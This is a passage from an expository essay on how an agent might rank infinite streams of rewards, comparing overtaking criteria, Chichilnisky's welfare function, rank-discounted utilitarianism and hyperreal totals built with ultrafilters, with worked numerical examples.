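Their own criterion ranks x at least as high as y only if there is a finite set of periods such that x's total is at least as large as y's on that set and on every finite set containing it. In other words, x is better if finitely many of its gains outweigh any finite collection of its losses. For example, (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) is better than (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...), because it gains 2 in the first period and its later losses never add up to more than 1. Basu and Mitra's rule cannot rank this pair, since the second stream is higher in every period after the first. The new criterion satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and stationarity. It also satisfies Permutation Invariance, which means that reordering both streams in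 the same way never changes how they are ranked.

Asheim and colleagues also prove that it leaves two streams, x and y, unranked if and only if x leads at every date under some ordering of the periods and y leads at every date under another. When the agent adds rewards, this happens if x's gains and losses relative to y both have infinite totals, or if there are infinitely many of each and their totals are finite and equal.

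The table below compares the criteria on the three pairs of alternating streams. Fixed-step overtaking, one of the rules compatible with fixed-step anonymity, uses running totals only at every kth date, for some fixed k.

| Criterion | (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, ...) against (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...) | (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) against (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) |
|---|---|---|---|
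| Basu and Mitra's rule | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Strict overtaking | First is better | Unranked | Unranked |
| Catching-up | First is better | First is better | Unranked |
| Fixed-step overtaking | First is better | Tied | Second is better |
| Limit of discounted sums | First is better | First is better | Tied |
| Time-invariant overtaking | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

Asheim and colleagues regard some of these gaps as a merit and warn against "excessive comparability". They argue that if generations count equally, the order in which we count them should not matter. This seems too strict for a single agent, whose days come in a fixed order. The criterion, like any rule that satisfies Permutation Invariance, cannot rank a stream with a 1 in ninety-nine of every hundred periods above one with a 1 only in the remaining period of each hundred.

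### Is it irrational to leave streams unranked?

*Sustainable Development* (2013) calls the overtaking criterion and Ramsey's criterion "seriously incomplete" because they fail to rank many reasonable paths. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* defends completeness and continuity as normatively appealing and possibly essential for economic applications, and weakens Pareto to keep them. Its long-run average ignores any gain whose total is finite, but the paper shows that its axioms also allow orderings that rank all bounded streams and agree with the catching-up criterion in a weak sense.

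A stronger version of the complaint relies on Zame's work, which *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* (Ben_West, 2015) summarises as showing that if we treat generations equally, we can almost never tell which of two populations is better. Zame's coin-flip argument does apply to explicit rules such as overtaking, but it draws every reward in both streams from the same distribution, so neither stream has better prospects. If the rewards in one stream average 0.51 and those in the other 0.50, then by the law of large numbers the first will almost certainly take a permanent lead. We can therefore infer little from the result about how often an agent facing a real choice would be unable to rank its options.

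Even so, the agent will leave some pairs unranked, such as (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). Leaving them unranked is different from being indifferent between them. If the two streams were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. Under catching-up, the first stream's lead in total reward alternates between 1 and −1. Adding 0.5 to its first reward changes these leads to 1.5 and −0.5, so the pair is still unranked. That reward must rise by at least 1 before the agent prefers the first stream, or fall by at least 1 before it prefers the second.

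The agent doesn't seem to be missing some fact about this pair, because the comparison depends on how the periods are grouped. If we group periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, the second stream gets 2 from every group, while the first gets 1 from the first group and 2 from each of the others, so the second is ahead by 1. If we instead leave period 1 on its own and group 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on, both streams get 2 from every group and the first also gets 1 from period 1, so the first is ahead by 1. Equal treatment gives no reason to favour either grouping, just as it gives no reason to favour either of the two sets of neighbour swaps that strong Pareto won't allow together. The limit of discounted sums puts the difference at zero, halfway between the two results. An ultrafilter would pick a winner by stipulating that either the odd dates or the even dates decide.

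I think it is reasonable to call this gap in the ordering accurate, because the agent has added up everything there is to add, and the answer still depends on a choice that none of its principles covers. The agent could also reasonably adopt the Compensation Principle and call the pair a tie. But completeness can't make the tie correct, because fixed-step anonymity also ranks this pair and gives a different answer.

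The defence doesn't extend to every gap in the ordering. Basu and Mitra's rule leaves (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, ...) and (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...) unranked, although the first has the larger running total at every date. An agent who doesn't rank these two streams seems to be overlooking something.

### Choosing between unranked options

An incomplete ordering can still guide choice. The agent can rule out any option that is worse than another available one, and choose freely among those that remain. Asheim and colleagues point out that few options may remain, even when the ordering leaves many pairs unranked.

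Choosing freely between unranked streams can leave an agent worse off after a series of decisions. Suppose an agent that uses the catching-up criterion holds (1.5, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...). Someone offers to exchange it for (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). The two are unranked, so the agent may accept. Someone then offers (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) in exchange for the new stream. These two are also unranked, so the agent may accept again. It has now lost 0.5 in the first period and gained nothing.

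Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, this agent was never *required* to make either exchange. It can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already held or turned down. In the example, it may take the first exchange but must then refuse the second.

When the agent receives an offer, the policy always permits at least one of two choices, keeping what it has or accepting the offer. Suppose that what the agent holds is not worse than anything it has held or turned down. Keeping it would break the policy only if the new offer were better, and accepting would break the policy only if the offer were worse than some earlier option. If both were true, then by transitivity what the agent holds would already be worse than that earlier option, contradicting the assumption. So after any finite number of offers, what the agent holds is not worse than anything it gave up.

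The drawback of this policy, as of settling unranked pairs one at a time, is that the agent's choices depend on its history. An agent with no memory could instead exchange only for something strictly better, which also prevents losses but can miss gains. Starting from (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...), such an agent would refuse (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) even if accepting it were the only way to get (1.5, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...). An agent that can foresee the whole series of offers needs neither policy, because it can compare the final outcomes and avoid any plan that leads to a worse one.

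An agent can still suffer a sure loss when the offers never end, even if its ordering is complete. Suppose an agent is due a single reward of 1/2 in period 1. It can exchange this for 2/3 in period 2, then for 3/4 in period 3, and so on, deciding each time just before the reward arrives. Under finite anonymity and strong Pareto, every exchange is a strict improvement, so an agent that satisfies both axioms and accepts every improvement will wait forever and receive nothing. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so it stops at the third. The patient agent can protect itself by fixing a stopping date in advance, but a later date would always have been better.

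## Can a real-valued function give weight to the far future?

Basu and Mitra's theorem implies that an agent that scores every stream with a real number must give up either finite anonymity or strong Pareto. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky kept strong Pareto and required a weaker kind of equal treatment, between the present and the far future instead of between individual dates. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), she stated this requirement as two axioms, each ruling out a kind of dictatorship.

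Under a *dictatorship of the present*, whenever the agent prefers x to y, there is a date after which no change to the rewards of either stream, or both, would alter that preference. The date may differ from one pair of streams to another. Under a *dictatorship of the future*, whenever the agent prefers x to y, it still does after any change to both streams' rewards in any finite number of opening periods.

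Discounted sums are dictatorships of the present when rewards are bounded. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, with weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 1. The periods after the 51st have a total weight of about 0.0046. If stream x scores 0.01 more than stream y, changing the rewards after period 51 can lower x's score by at most 0.0046 and raise y's by at most the same amount, so x stays ahead. Such a date exists for every discount factor below 1, but it is later for factors closer to 1. With a factor of 0.999, it is period 5,296.

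Rules that depend only on a stream's long-run behavior fail the other axiom, because changing finitely many rewards affects neither the stream's limit nor its long-run average.

An agent that satisfies strong Pareto can't be under a dictatorship of the future, since it must prefer (1, 0, 0, ...) to (0, 0, 0, ...), which differ only in the first period. Given strong Pareto, then, only the axiom against dictatorship of the present adds a restriction. Scoring streams by their lowest reward satisfies both dictatorship axioms but violates strong Pareto, and the overtaking criterion leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Chichilnisky (1997) reviews these and other known criteria in *What Is Sustainable Development?* and finds that none is complete, strongly Paretian and free of both dictatorships.

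### A discounted part and a tail part

Chichilnisky's solution is to add the two kinds of dictatorship together. For streams that settle towards a limit, a simple version is

W(x) = (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of x) + γ × (limit of x),

where γ is a weight between 0 and 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal weights on the discounted sum and the limit (γ = 1/2), a stream that has 1 for fifty periods and 0 forever after scores about 0.497, because its discounted sum is about 0.995 and its limit is 0. A constant stream of 0.5 scores higher, at 0.5, because its discounted sum and limit are both 0.5. Discounting alone reverses this ranking, with 0.995 against 0.5. The constant stream still scores higher if the run of 1s is longer, because any finite number of 1s followed by zeros scores less than 0.5.

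This changes the ranking in the forest example that Lauwers uses against discounting. Ruining the forest has a discounted score of about 0.3025, against 0.25 for sustainable cutting. But ruin has a limit of 0, so any γ above about 0.174 ranks sustainable cutting higher. In Chichilnisky's own, more general version of the example, for every discount factor there is some forest that a discounting planner would destroy but a planner who puts enough weight on the limit would keep.

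Chichilnisky also proved that every suitable function has this structure, if it is continuous in the sup metric and trades rewards between any two periods at a constant rate. It must then have the form

W(x) = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + ... + φ(x),

where the λs are positive and have a finite total, and φ is a non-zero function that ignores any finite set of periods.

φ comes from the weights of sets of periods, where a set's weight is the score of the stream with 1s in that set and 0s elsewhere. The weight of period t alone is λₜ. The λs of the first n periods never add up to more than the score of (1, 1, 1, ...), so the sum of all the λs is finite, but it can be less than that score. In the example above, the λs add up to 1/2, whereas (1, 1, 1, ...) scores 1. The remaining 1/2 belongs to no finite set of periods, and φ distributes it among the infinite sets. By a theorem of Kōsaku Yosida and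 Edwin Hewitt, the weights always split into a part given by the λs and a part given by φ. The present would dictate if φ were zero, and the future would dictate if all the λs were zero.

### Why this is not patience

An agent with these preferences still discounts. In the example, it scores (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) at 0.05 and (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) at 0.045, so it prefers the earlier reward. The tail part can't offset this preference because swapping rewards among finitely many periods doesn't change its value. The agent therefore violates finite anonymity, the axiom in Diamond's theorem. The λs must approach zero because their sum is finite, but they need not shrink at a constant rate or even in every period.

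As a result, the agent gives weight to the far future as a whole but almost none to any particular part of it. Suppose a project pays 1 in every period from the 100th to the millionth. These 999,901 rewards add about 0.000015 to the score. Making the payments permanent adds another 0.5. An agent that objects to discounting because it thinks a distant reward is worth as much as a near one would find this almost as objectionable.

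If the world is certain to end by some known date, every option has the same limit and the agent behaves like a discounter. Chichilnisky accepts that life on Earth will end, and replies with a result about a renewable resource, such as a forest, that people value both for its harvest and for its standing stock. The *green golden rule* is the plan that gives the highest utility such a resource can provide forever. As T grows, a planner who weights T periods equally follows a path closer and closer to this plan. The best path under Chichilnisky's criterion approaches the same plan, so the criterion resembles equal treatment over a long but finite horizon.

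However, a best path exists in this model only if the discount rate falls to zero over time. When the rate is constant, the agent can follow the discounter's path for a while and only then start building up the stock. Delaying longer raises the discounted part and leaves the limit unchanged, so a longer delay is always better, but delaying forever is worse, and no path is best. When the rate falls to zero, the discounted part alone leads to the green golden rule, so the tail part doesn't change the best path.

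Chichilnisky cites surveys suggesting that people discount more distant projects at lower annual rates, and counts this as support for including a tail part. The implied rates are about 15 per cent or more for delays of up to five years, 10 per cent for about ten years, 5 per cent for thirty to fifty years and 2 per cent for a hundred. But a discounted sum with a falling rate fits this evidence without any tail part.

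### Streams without a limit

For streams that have a limit, we can define φ as that limit. For other streams, φ must assign scores that keep the rates of exchange constant, which means that the score of the sum of two streams must equal the sum of their scores. The scores of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) must therefore add up to the score of (1, 1, 1, ...), which is 1. We could use the long-run average, which gives each of the two streams 1/2, but streams with rapidly lengthening blocks of 1s and 0s have no long-run average either.

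Chichilnisky handles these cases with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which implies that the limit extends to a suitable function φ on all bounded streams but gives no rule for calculating it. Lauwers points out that no explicit rule is possible, because any such φ is non-constructive. The resulting W is continuous and assigns every stream a number, but not all of these numbers can be calculated.

Lauwers mentions two ways around the problem. One is to rank only streams whose long-run behaviour is well defined. The other is to replace φ with the limit inferior, the long-run floor of a stream, which exists for every bounded stream. The second approach gives an explicit and complete ranking that satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and both of Chichilnisky's axioms. But the agent loses the constant rate of exchange, because the floors of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are both 0 while the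 floor of their sum is 1.

This loss can reverse a preference. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal weights, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, ...) scores about 0.13, and a constant stream of 0.2 scores 0.2. Adding (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, ...) to both streams turns the first into a constant 0.5, which scores 0.5, and the second into (0.2, 0.7, 0.2, 0.7, ...), which scores about 0.32. The reversal is defensible if the agent dislikes recurring bad periods, since the added rewards fill the gaps in the first stream, but it would be hard to defend if the agent only adds up rewards.

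### Stationarity brings the dictatorship back

Chichilnisky's function is not stationary, and Asheim and colleagues show why in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*. They prove that any monotone welfare function satisfying continuity, strong Pareto and stationarity is a dictatorship of the present on the set of converging streams (Proposition 1).

The proof uses Koopmans's recursion, in which g(a, U) is the score of a stream that starts with a and continues with a stream of score U. We scale the scores so that each constant stream (x, x, x, ...) scores x, then put more and more copies of a reward a below 1 in front of (1, 1, 1, ...), the best possible stream. Each copy lowers the score, which approaches some level c. Because g is continuous, one more copy of a must leave c unchanged, so g(a, c) = c. If c were above a, strong Pareto would make g(a, c) less than g(c, c),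 which is c, so c must equal a. The score is therefore almost a once there are enough copies of a in front, even though the best possible stream follows them. Likewise, enough copies of b followed by zeros score almost b.

So if a is less than b, a long enough run of b followed by the worst possible future is better than an equally long run of a followed by the best. With a discount factor of 0.9, eighteen periods are enough when a is 0.4 and b is 0.6. The run of 0.4s followed by 1s forever scores about 0.490, and the run of 0.6s followed by 0s forever scores about 0.510.

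To extend this to another converging stream x, we pick a date after which its rewards all stay very close to their limit. We replace the rewards after that date with a long run of a reward slightly above the limit, followed by 1s forever. By the first step, this continuation is as good as a constant stream slightly above the limit, so the new stream is as good as one that is close to x in the sup metric. By continuity, the new stream's score is close to that of x. A perfect or terrible future from a late enough date therefore changes the score of x by as little as we like. Asheim and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for comparisons that involve streams without a limit.

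The proposition requires continuity, but it does not assume a discounted sum or even the independence condition from which Koopmans derived one. Asheim and colleagues give an example that satisfies all the conditions except continuity and is not a dictatorship of the present. If a stream of non-negative rewards has a finite total S, it scores S/(1 + S), which is less than 1. If its total is infinite, it scores 1 plus its discounted sum. An agent with this function prefers 0.001 forever to a million periods at 1 followed by zeros, so the far future counts. But the agent compares any two streams with infinite totals by their discounted sums, and these streams include every one that stays above some positive level. Asheim and colleagues say they could not find an attractive function of this kind.

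### An agent at odds with its later selves

An agent without stationary preferences has to choose between keeping to its plans and using the same rule at every date. This conflict arises with Chichilnisky's function because delaying a stream shrinks its discounted part but not its limit. Suppose again that the discount factor is 0.9 and the weights are equal, and that from period two the agent can have either 0.49 forever or fifty periods at 1 followed by zeros. The period-one reward adds the same amount to both options. Later rewards add about 0.466 for the steady stream and 0.448 for the other, so in period one the agent plans to take the steady stream. When it applies the same rule in period two, the steady stream scores 0.49 and the other scores about 0.497, so it abandons the plan.

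The reversal happens because the discounted rewards gain weight when they move one period closer, while the limit gets no closer. The agent could stay consistent by keeping its original weights, but it would gradually stop balancing the present against the future and come to care almost only about the limit. The limit would have about 74 per cent of the remaining weight after ten periods and about 99.5 per cent after fifty.

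Asheim and Ekeland (2014), in *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game*, keep the rule the same at every date and ask what happens when each generation knows that later ones will also use it. They work with Ramsey's model of saving, where no plan is best under Chichilnisky's criterion, for the same reason as with the renewable resource. Each generation decides how much to consume based on the stock it inherits, which may be capital or a natural resource. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no generation gains by changing its own.

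If the strategies vary smoothly with the stock, the weight on the limit has no effect, and the outcome is the same as under plain discounting. Later generations will bring the stock to the same long-run level whatever the present one does, so each generation does best by maximising the discounted part.

Strategies with a sudden jump allow another outcome. Suppose later generations will maintain the stock if it is at or above some threshold, but will run it down to the discounter's level if it falls below. A generation at the threshold can now permanently lower the limit by consuming a little more. If the threshold is not too high, that generation prefers to conserve.

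How much generations conserve depends on the stock's marginal return, which falls as the stock grows. A discounter with a discount rate of 4 per cent runs a large stock down until its marginal return rises to 4 per cent. Asheim and Ekeland consider generations that each choose an almost best equilibrium and expect their successors to do the same. If these generations give the limit half the weight, they keep any initial stock with a marginal return between 2 and 4 per cent, and run a larger one down only until its return reaches 2 per cent. They build up a smaller stock as discounters would, until its return falls to 4 per cent.

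For a single agent, the later generations are its own later selves. Its concern for the far future affects its actions only if it expects a lapse to be permanent, and even then the concern only leads it to preserve what it already has.

### Three other functions

Other economists have kept real-valued scores and given up different axioms. The following three functions are all continuous in the sup metric and satisfy only weaker forms of strong Pareto.

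The long-run average satisfies both finite anonymity and stationarity. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* proves that, among streams that have a long-run average, ranking by that average is the only complete ordering that satisfies finite anonymity, uniform Pareto, continuity and two further axioms. Under one of these, adding the same amount to both streams' rewards in a single period leaves their ranking unchanged. Combined with finite anonymity, this axiom lets the agent move rewards between two periods without loss, as does the similar axiom behind Basu and Mitra's rule.

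The other axiom, *mean consistency*, involves replacing every reward after period T with the average of the first T rewards. If x modified this way is at least as good as y modified this way for every sufficiently large T, then x must be at least as good as y. Moving rewards between the first T periods turns each modified stream into a constant stream at its average, so the one with the higher average is better by uniform Pareto. For streams without a long-run average, the agent can use the lowest value that the running average keeps approaching, an explicit rule that satisfies the same axioms. The main objection to the long-run average is that it is a dictatorship of the future.

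*Sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, which Asheim and Mitra introduced in 2010, keeps stationarity and gives some weight to both the present and the far future. It works like discounting, except that if the first reward is higher than the score of everything after it, the stream scores the same as its continuation. With a discount factor of 0.9 and utility equal to reward, (0, 0.5, 0.5, ...) scores 0.45, but (1, 0.5, 0.5, ...) scores 0.5, the same as 0.5 forever. When the present is better off than the future, increasing the present reward therefore doesn't raise the score. A present sacrifice that permanently improves the future does raise it, provided the present remains better off.

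This agent is still impatient. It scores (0.5, 0, 1, 1, ...) at 0.86 and (0, 0.5, 1, 1, ...) at 0.855. An example by Asheim, which Lauwers reports, can show that the agent also violates the independence condition behind Koopmans's discounted sum. If every later reward is 1, the agent prefers opening rewards of (0, 0.75), which score about 0.878, to (0.25, 0.25), which score about 0.858. If every later reward is 0.25, it prefers (0.25, 0.25), which now score 0.25, to (0, 0.75), which score 0.225. In the second case 0.75 is the best reward in the stream, so an agent that cares about the worse-off periods has a reason to treat it differently.

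Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which gives the lowest reward the most weight whatever its date, satisfies finite anonymity but violates stationarity. Asheim and colleagues illustrate the violation with a discount factor of 1/2. The agent prefers (0, 1, 1, ...), which scores 0.5, to 0.4 forever. Adding an initial reward of 0.4 to both streams gives (0.4, 0, 1, 1, ...) and 0.4 forever. Sorted from lowest to highest, the first stream becomes (0, 0.4, 1, 1, ...), which scores only 0.35. The preference reverses because the added 0.4 is the second-lowest reward and takes weight away from the 1s.

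The table below compares the functions, using a discount factor of 0.9 and, for Chichilnisky's, equal weights. All five assign 0.5 to a constant stream of 0.5.

| Function | Axioms it gives up | Fifty 1s, then 0 forever | (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) | (1, 0.5, 0.5, ...) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Finite anonymity, no dictatorship of the present | 0.995 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Chichilnisky's function | Finite anonymity, stationarity | 0.497 | 0.95 | 0.525 |
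| Long-run average | Strong Pareto, no dictatorship of the future | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | Finite anonymity, strong Pareto | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | Strong Pareto, stationarity | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The last three functions also violate weak Pareto, since they tie (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) with (0, 0, 0, ...).

In Ramsey's model, the sustainable and rank-discounted rules avoid the difficulties of Chichilnisky's rule. Asheim and Ekeland report that both have a best plan, which an agent can follow without later wanting to change it. If the initial capital stock is small, the agent accumulates capital as a discounter would. If it is larger, the agent keeps it constant as long as its marginal return is not negative, and so conserves more than the generations in the game do.

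Of the two, rank-discounting is more attractive to an agent who objects to favouring particular dates. The drawback is that it gives no weight to the extra 0.5 in (1, 0.5, 0.5, ...).

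## Do infinite and infinitesimal utilities avoid the theorems?

Basu and Mitra's theorem shows that an agent cannot satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto if it scores streams with real numbers. Pivato (2008), in *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions*, instead used *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinite and infinitesimal numbers as well as the real numbers. The resulting ordering is complete and strongly Paretian, does not discount, and satisfies both of Chichilnisky's axioms against dictatorship.

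Others reached the idea separately. According to Pivato's *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products* (2011, published in *Theory and Decision* in 2014), Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel defined a function of this kind in 2003. Ord suggested it in 2004 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who included it in his 2011 paper "Infinite ethics". Bostrom was addressing a problem that the wiki entry *Infinities In Ethics* calls infinitarian paralysis. If the world already contains infinite value, and infinity plus one is still infinity, then no good deed makes the total larger. One group of solutions he considered, which includes hyperreal totals, changes how values add up.

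### Why the real numbers run out

The real numbers have the *Archimedean property*: for any positive number a and any number b, enough copies of a add up to at least b. Pairs of numbers in lexicographic order lack it. If we add pairs term by term, no number of copies of (0, 1) reaches (1, 0), because the first term stays at 0. Pivato cites Otto Hölder's theorem that a system of values we can add, subtract and put in order is Archimedean if and only if it is a copy of part of the real numbers. So if an agent's scores form such a system and real numbers can't represent them, some scores must be infinite compared with others.

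Basu and Mitra's proof gives every r between 0 and 1 its own interval of scores, from the score of stream x(r) to the score of stream y(r), and picks a fraction from each interval. Suppose we score these streams by their total reward and allow different infinite totals. Since y(r) has one more 1 than x(r), each interval has length 1. For any s above r, x(s) has infinitely many more 1s than x(r), so the interval for s lies infinitely far above the interval for r. The real line can't hold that many separate intervals of length 1, but the hyperreals can. The proof then fails when it picks the fractions, because every total is infinite and so no ordinary fraction lies in any of the intervals.

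### Building a hyperreal total

The construction starts from running totals, as the overtaking criterion does. That criterion leaves a pair unranked if the lead keeps changing hands. An *ultrafilter* settles these cases by classifying every set of dates as decisive or not, under four conditions:

- A set that leaves out only finitely many dates is decisive.
- Any set that contains a decisive set is decisive.
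- The dates that two decisive sets share form a decisive set.
- For every set of dates, either that set or the set of all other dates is decisive, but not both.

We now rank x at least as high as y if x's running total is at least as high as y's on a decisive set of dates.

This ordering is complete by the last condition. If the dates at which x is level or ahead are not decisive, then the remaining dates are, and y is ahead at all of them. The ordering is also transitive. If x is at least level with y on one decisive set, and y with z on another, then x is at least level with z on the dates common to both sets, which are decisive by the third condition. Finite anonymity holds because rearranging the first n rewards leaves the running total unchanged from date n on, and those dates are decisive. Strong Pareto holds because if one period gains and none loses, the running total is higher from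 that period on.

To turn the ordering into scores, we treat two sequences of running totals as the same hyperreal number if they agree on a decisive set of dates. The number for 1, 2, 3, ... is called ω, and arithmetic works term by term. Ord gives these examples:

| Stream | Running totals | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, ...) | 1, 2, 3, ... | ω |
| (0, 1, 1, ...) | 0, 1, 2, ... | ω − 1 |
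| (2, 2, 2, ...) | 2, 4, 6, ... | 2ω |
| 1 in periods 1, 4, 9, ..., otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2, ... | √ω, rounded down |
| (1, 2, 4, ...) | 1, 3, 7, ... | 2^ω − 1 |

The fourth total is infinite but smaller than every fixed positive fraction of ω. That stream has the same long-run average as (0, 0, 0, ...), and the first two streams also have the same average as each other. The hyperreal totals differ in both cases.

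Diamond's theorem still applies, so the ordering is discontinuous in the sup metric. In the staircase example, the rotated streams come as close to x as we like, but their totals all stay exactly 1 above that of x. (Pivato's 2008 paper calls its welfare function continuous, but this can't mean that the ordering is continuous in the sup metric.)

### Which ultrafilter?

The choice of ultrafilter determines the ranking of (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), the pair that the overtaking criterion couldn't rank. The first stream's running total is 1 higher at odd dates and 1 lower at even ones. The ultrafilter makes either the odd dates or the even dates decisive, so the first stream is better by 1 if the odd dates are decisive and worse by 1 if the even dates are.

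The disagreement can also be infinite. Ord's example is the stream (1, −2, 3, −4, ...), whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, .... Its total is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd dates are decisive and −ω/2 if the even dates are. Two agents with the same principles could therefore disagree about this stream, one regarding it as infinitely better than nothing and the other as infinitely worse.

The agent can narrow the choice of ultrafilter by also accepting fixed-step anonymity, the principle that rearranging rewards within blocks of equal length makes no difference. It can then use an ultrafilter in which, for every k, the multiples of k are decisive. Such ultrafilters exist because any finite number of these sets share infinitely many dates. The even dates are then decisive, so (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) is better than (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...). Pivato proves a more general result of this kind for totals over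 finite sets of dates, which don't depend on the order of the periods. But uncountably many ultrafilters remain, and they rank some pairs of streams in opposite ways.

Ord asserts only what holds under every ultrafilter. Adding 7 to one reward of (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) then definitely improves the stream by 7, but it is indefinite whether the stream is better than nothing. This policy gives up completeness. As Ord acknowledges, the strict rankings on which all ultrafilters agree are exactly those of the overtaking criterion.

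Pivato suggests treating the disputed pairs as "virtually indifferent" for practical purposes. This relation can't be literal indifference, because a small improvement to one stream may leave the pair disputed.

In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, a favourable reply to Ord, Schmied is less worried about the arbitrariness. Schmied thinks many disputed cases, such as (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, ...) against (0, 0, 0, ...), are unclear to begin with, and that perhaps the mathematics should reflect that. This is a fair defence of Ord's policy, but it counts against committing to one ultrafilter, which would give a definite answer in these cases.

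Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters. Intuitively, half of them make the odd dates decisive, so the average total of (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) would be 1/4. The stream's discounted sum also approaches 1/4 as the discount factor approaches 1. Ord leaves this as a possibility because a suitable average is hard to define.

### Does the ultrafilter follow from axioms?

Pivato (2011) derives hyperreal totals from conditions on preferences. One condition is *separability*, under which rewards that two streams share do not affect their ranking. For streams that differ in only finitely many periods, Pivato proves that a ranking satisfies finite anonymity and separability if and only if it ranks them by the sum of some utility for each period. This utility need not equal the reward or be a real number.

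For an agent that compares worst rewards first, improving a period from 1 to 2 outweighs any number of improvements from 3 to 4. Its utilities for single periods must therefore be non-Archimedean, even when it compares finite streams. If we require that enough repetitions of any improvement outweigh any other improvement, single-period utilities can be real numbers. Infinite values then arise only when the agent adds up infinitely many periods.

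To extend the result to all streams, Pivato adds a condition that resembles the splicing condition behind overtaking. If a collection of finite sets of periods is decisive under the ultrafilter, and having x's rewards in each of these sets is at least as good as having y's, whatever happens in the other periods, then x must be at least as good as y. The three conditions together characterise hyperreal totals. But the last condition already refers to a particular ultrafilter, so the theorem gives an agent no reason to prefer one ultrafilter over another.

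### A shared first period can reverse the ranking

If we put the same reward in front of both (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), the first stream's lead in total reward so far changes from 1, −1, 1, −1, ... to 0, 1, −1, 1, −1, .... The first stream was ahead at odd dates and is now ahead at even ones. The agent's preference therefore switches from the first stream to the second if the odd dates are decisive, and from the second to the first if the even dates are. Every ultrafilter therefore violates stationarity.

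A reader commenting on Schmied gives a more extreme case, comparing (1, −1, 2, −2, ...) with (−1, 1, −2, 2, ...). If the even dates are decisive, both streams total 0, but putting a 0 in front of each changes the totals to ω/2 and −ω/2. If the odd dates are decisive, the totals differ infinitely at first, and adding the 0s makes them equal. The reader objects that a theory meant to avoid discounting gives an infinite difference where discounting would give a finite one.

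An agent that always counts the current period as the first will abandon some of its plans. Suppose that the odd dates are decisive, and that in period two the agent must choose between receiving (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) from then on. In period one it plans to take the second stream, but in period two it prefers the first. It could stay consistent by always counting from the original first period, but its ranking of the same two streams would then depend on whether the current date is odd or even.

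These reversals affect only pairs that strict overtaking leaves unranked, because that criterion is stationary and every ultrafilter agrees with it. They also come from the use of running totals, not from infinite values as such. For bounded streams, we can apply an ultrafilter to discounted sums instead. We compute the discounted sum of the differences, x minus y, at factors of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the ultrafilter turns this sequence of sums into a single hyperreal number, D. We rank x higher if D is above some positive real number, y higher if D is below some negative one, and the two as equal if D is zero or infinitesimal.

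This ordering is complete and transitive. It is also stationary, because putting a common reward in front of both streams multiplies D by a number infinitely close to 1, which can't change the ranking. Strong Pareto holds because a gain of 1 in any single period adds almost exactly 1 to D, and finite anonymity holds because the effect of a finite swap vanishes as the factor approaches 1. The ordering completes Jonsson and Voorneveld's limit criterion and, like that criterion, ties the alternating pair. It still needs an ultrafilter for streams whose discounted sums keep fluctuating as the factor approaches 1, and it can't rank streams such as (1, 2, 4, ...), whose discounted sums are infinite at factors of 1/2 or more.

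Hyperreal totals also change when a whole stream is delayed. Ord compares (1, 2, 3, ...) with (0, 1, 2, 3, ...), which has the same rewards one period later. The delay lowers the total by ω. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the first stream also gives the second, so any version of Pareto must rank the second lower, even without a bias towards the present.

If the total is finite, as with (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...), the delay lowers it by only an infinitesimal amount, which Ord describes as a kind of infinitesimal impatience. An agent can remove this impatience by rounding totals to ignore infinitesimal differences. The rounding preserves strong Pareto, because raising a reward always raises the total by at least a positive real amount.

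### Gambles with infinite values

Hyperreal totals show where a patient agent's preferences over gambles violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. A one-in-a-million chance of (1, 1, 1, ...), with nothing otherwise, is worth ω/1,000,000, which is more than any finite total. The same is true for any positive real probability, however small. A 1/ω chance of the same stream would be worth exactly 1, so a version of the axiom that allows infinitesimal probabilities could still hold.

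Ord calls theories with this feature *fanatical*, and guesses that the remedy is a limit on how much morality can demand of us. Such a limit might excuse a generation from sacrificing itself for a remote chance of endless benefits. It is less help to a single agent pursuing its own rewards, because that agent has no duty to be excused from and still has to determine which gamble is better.

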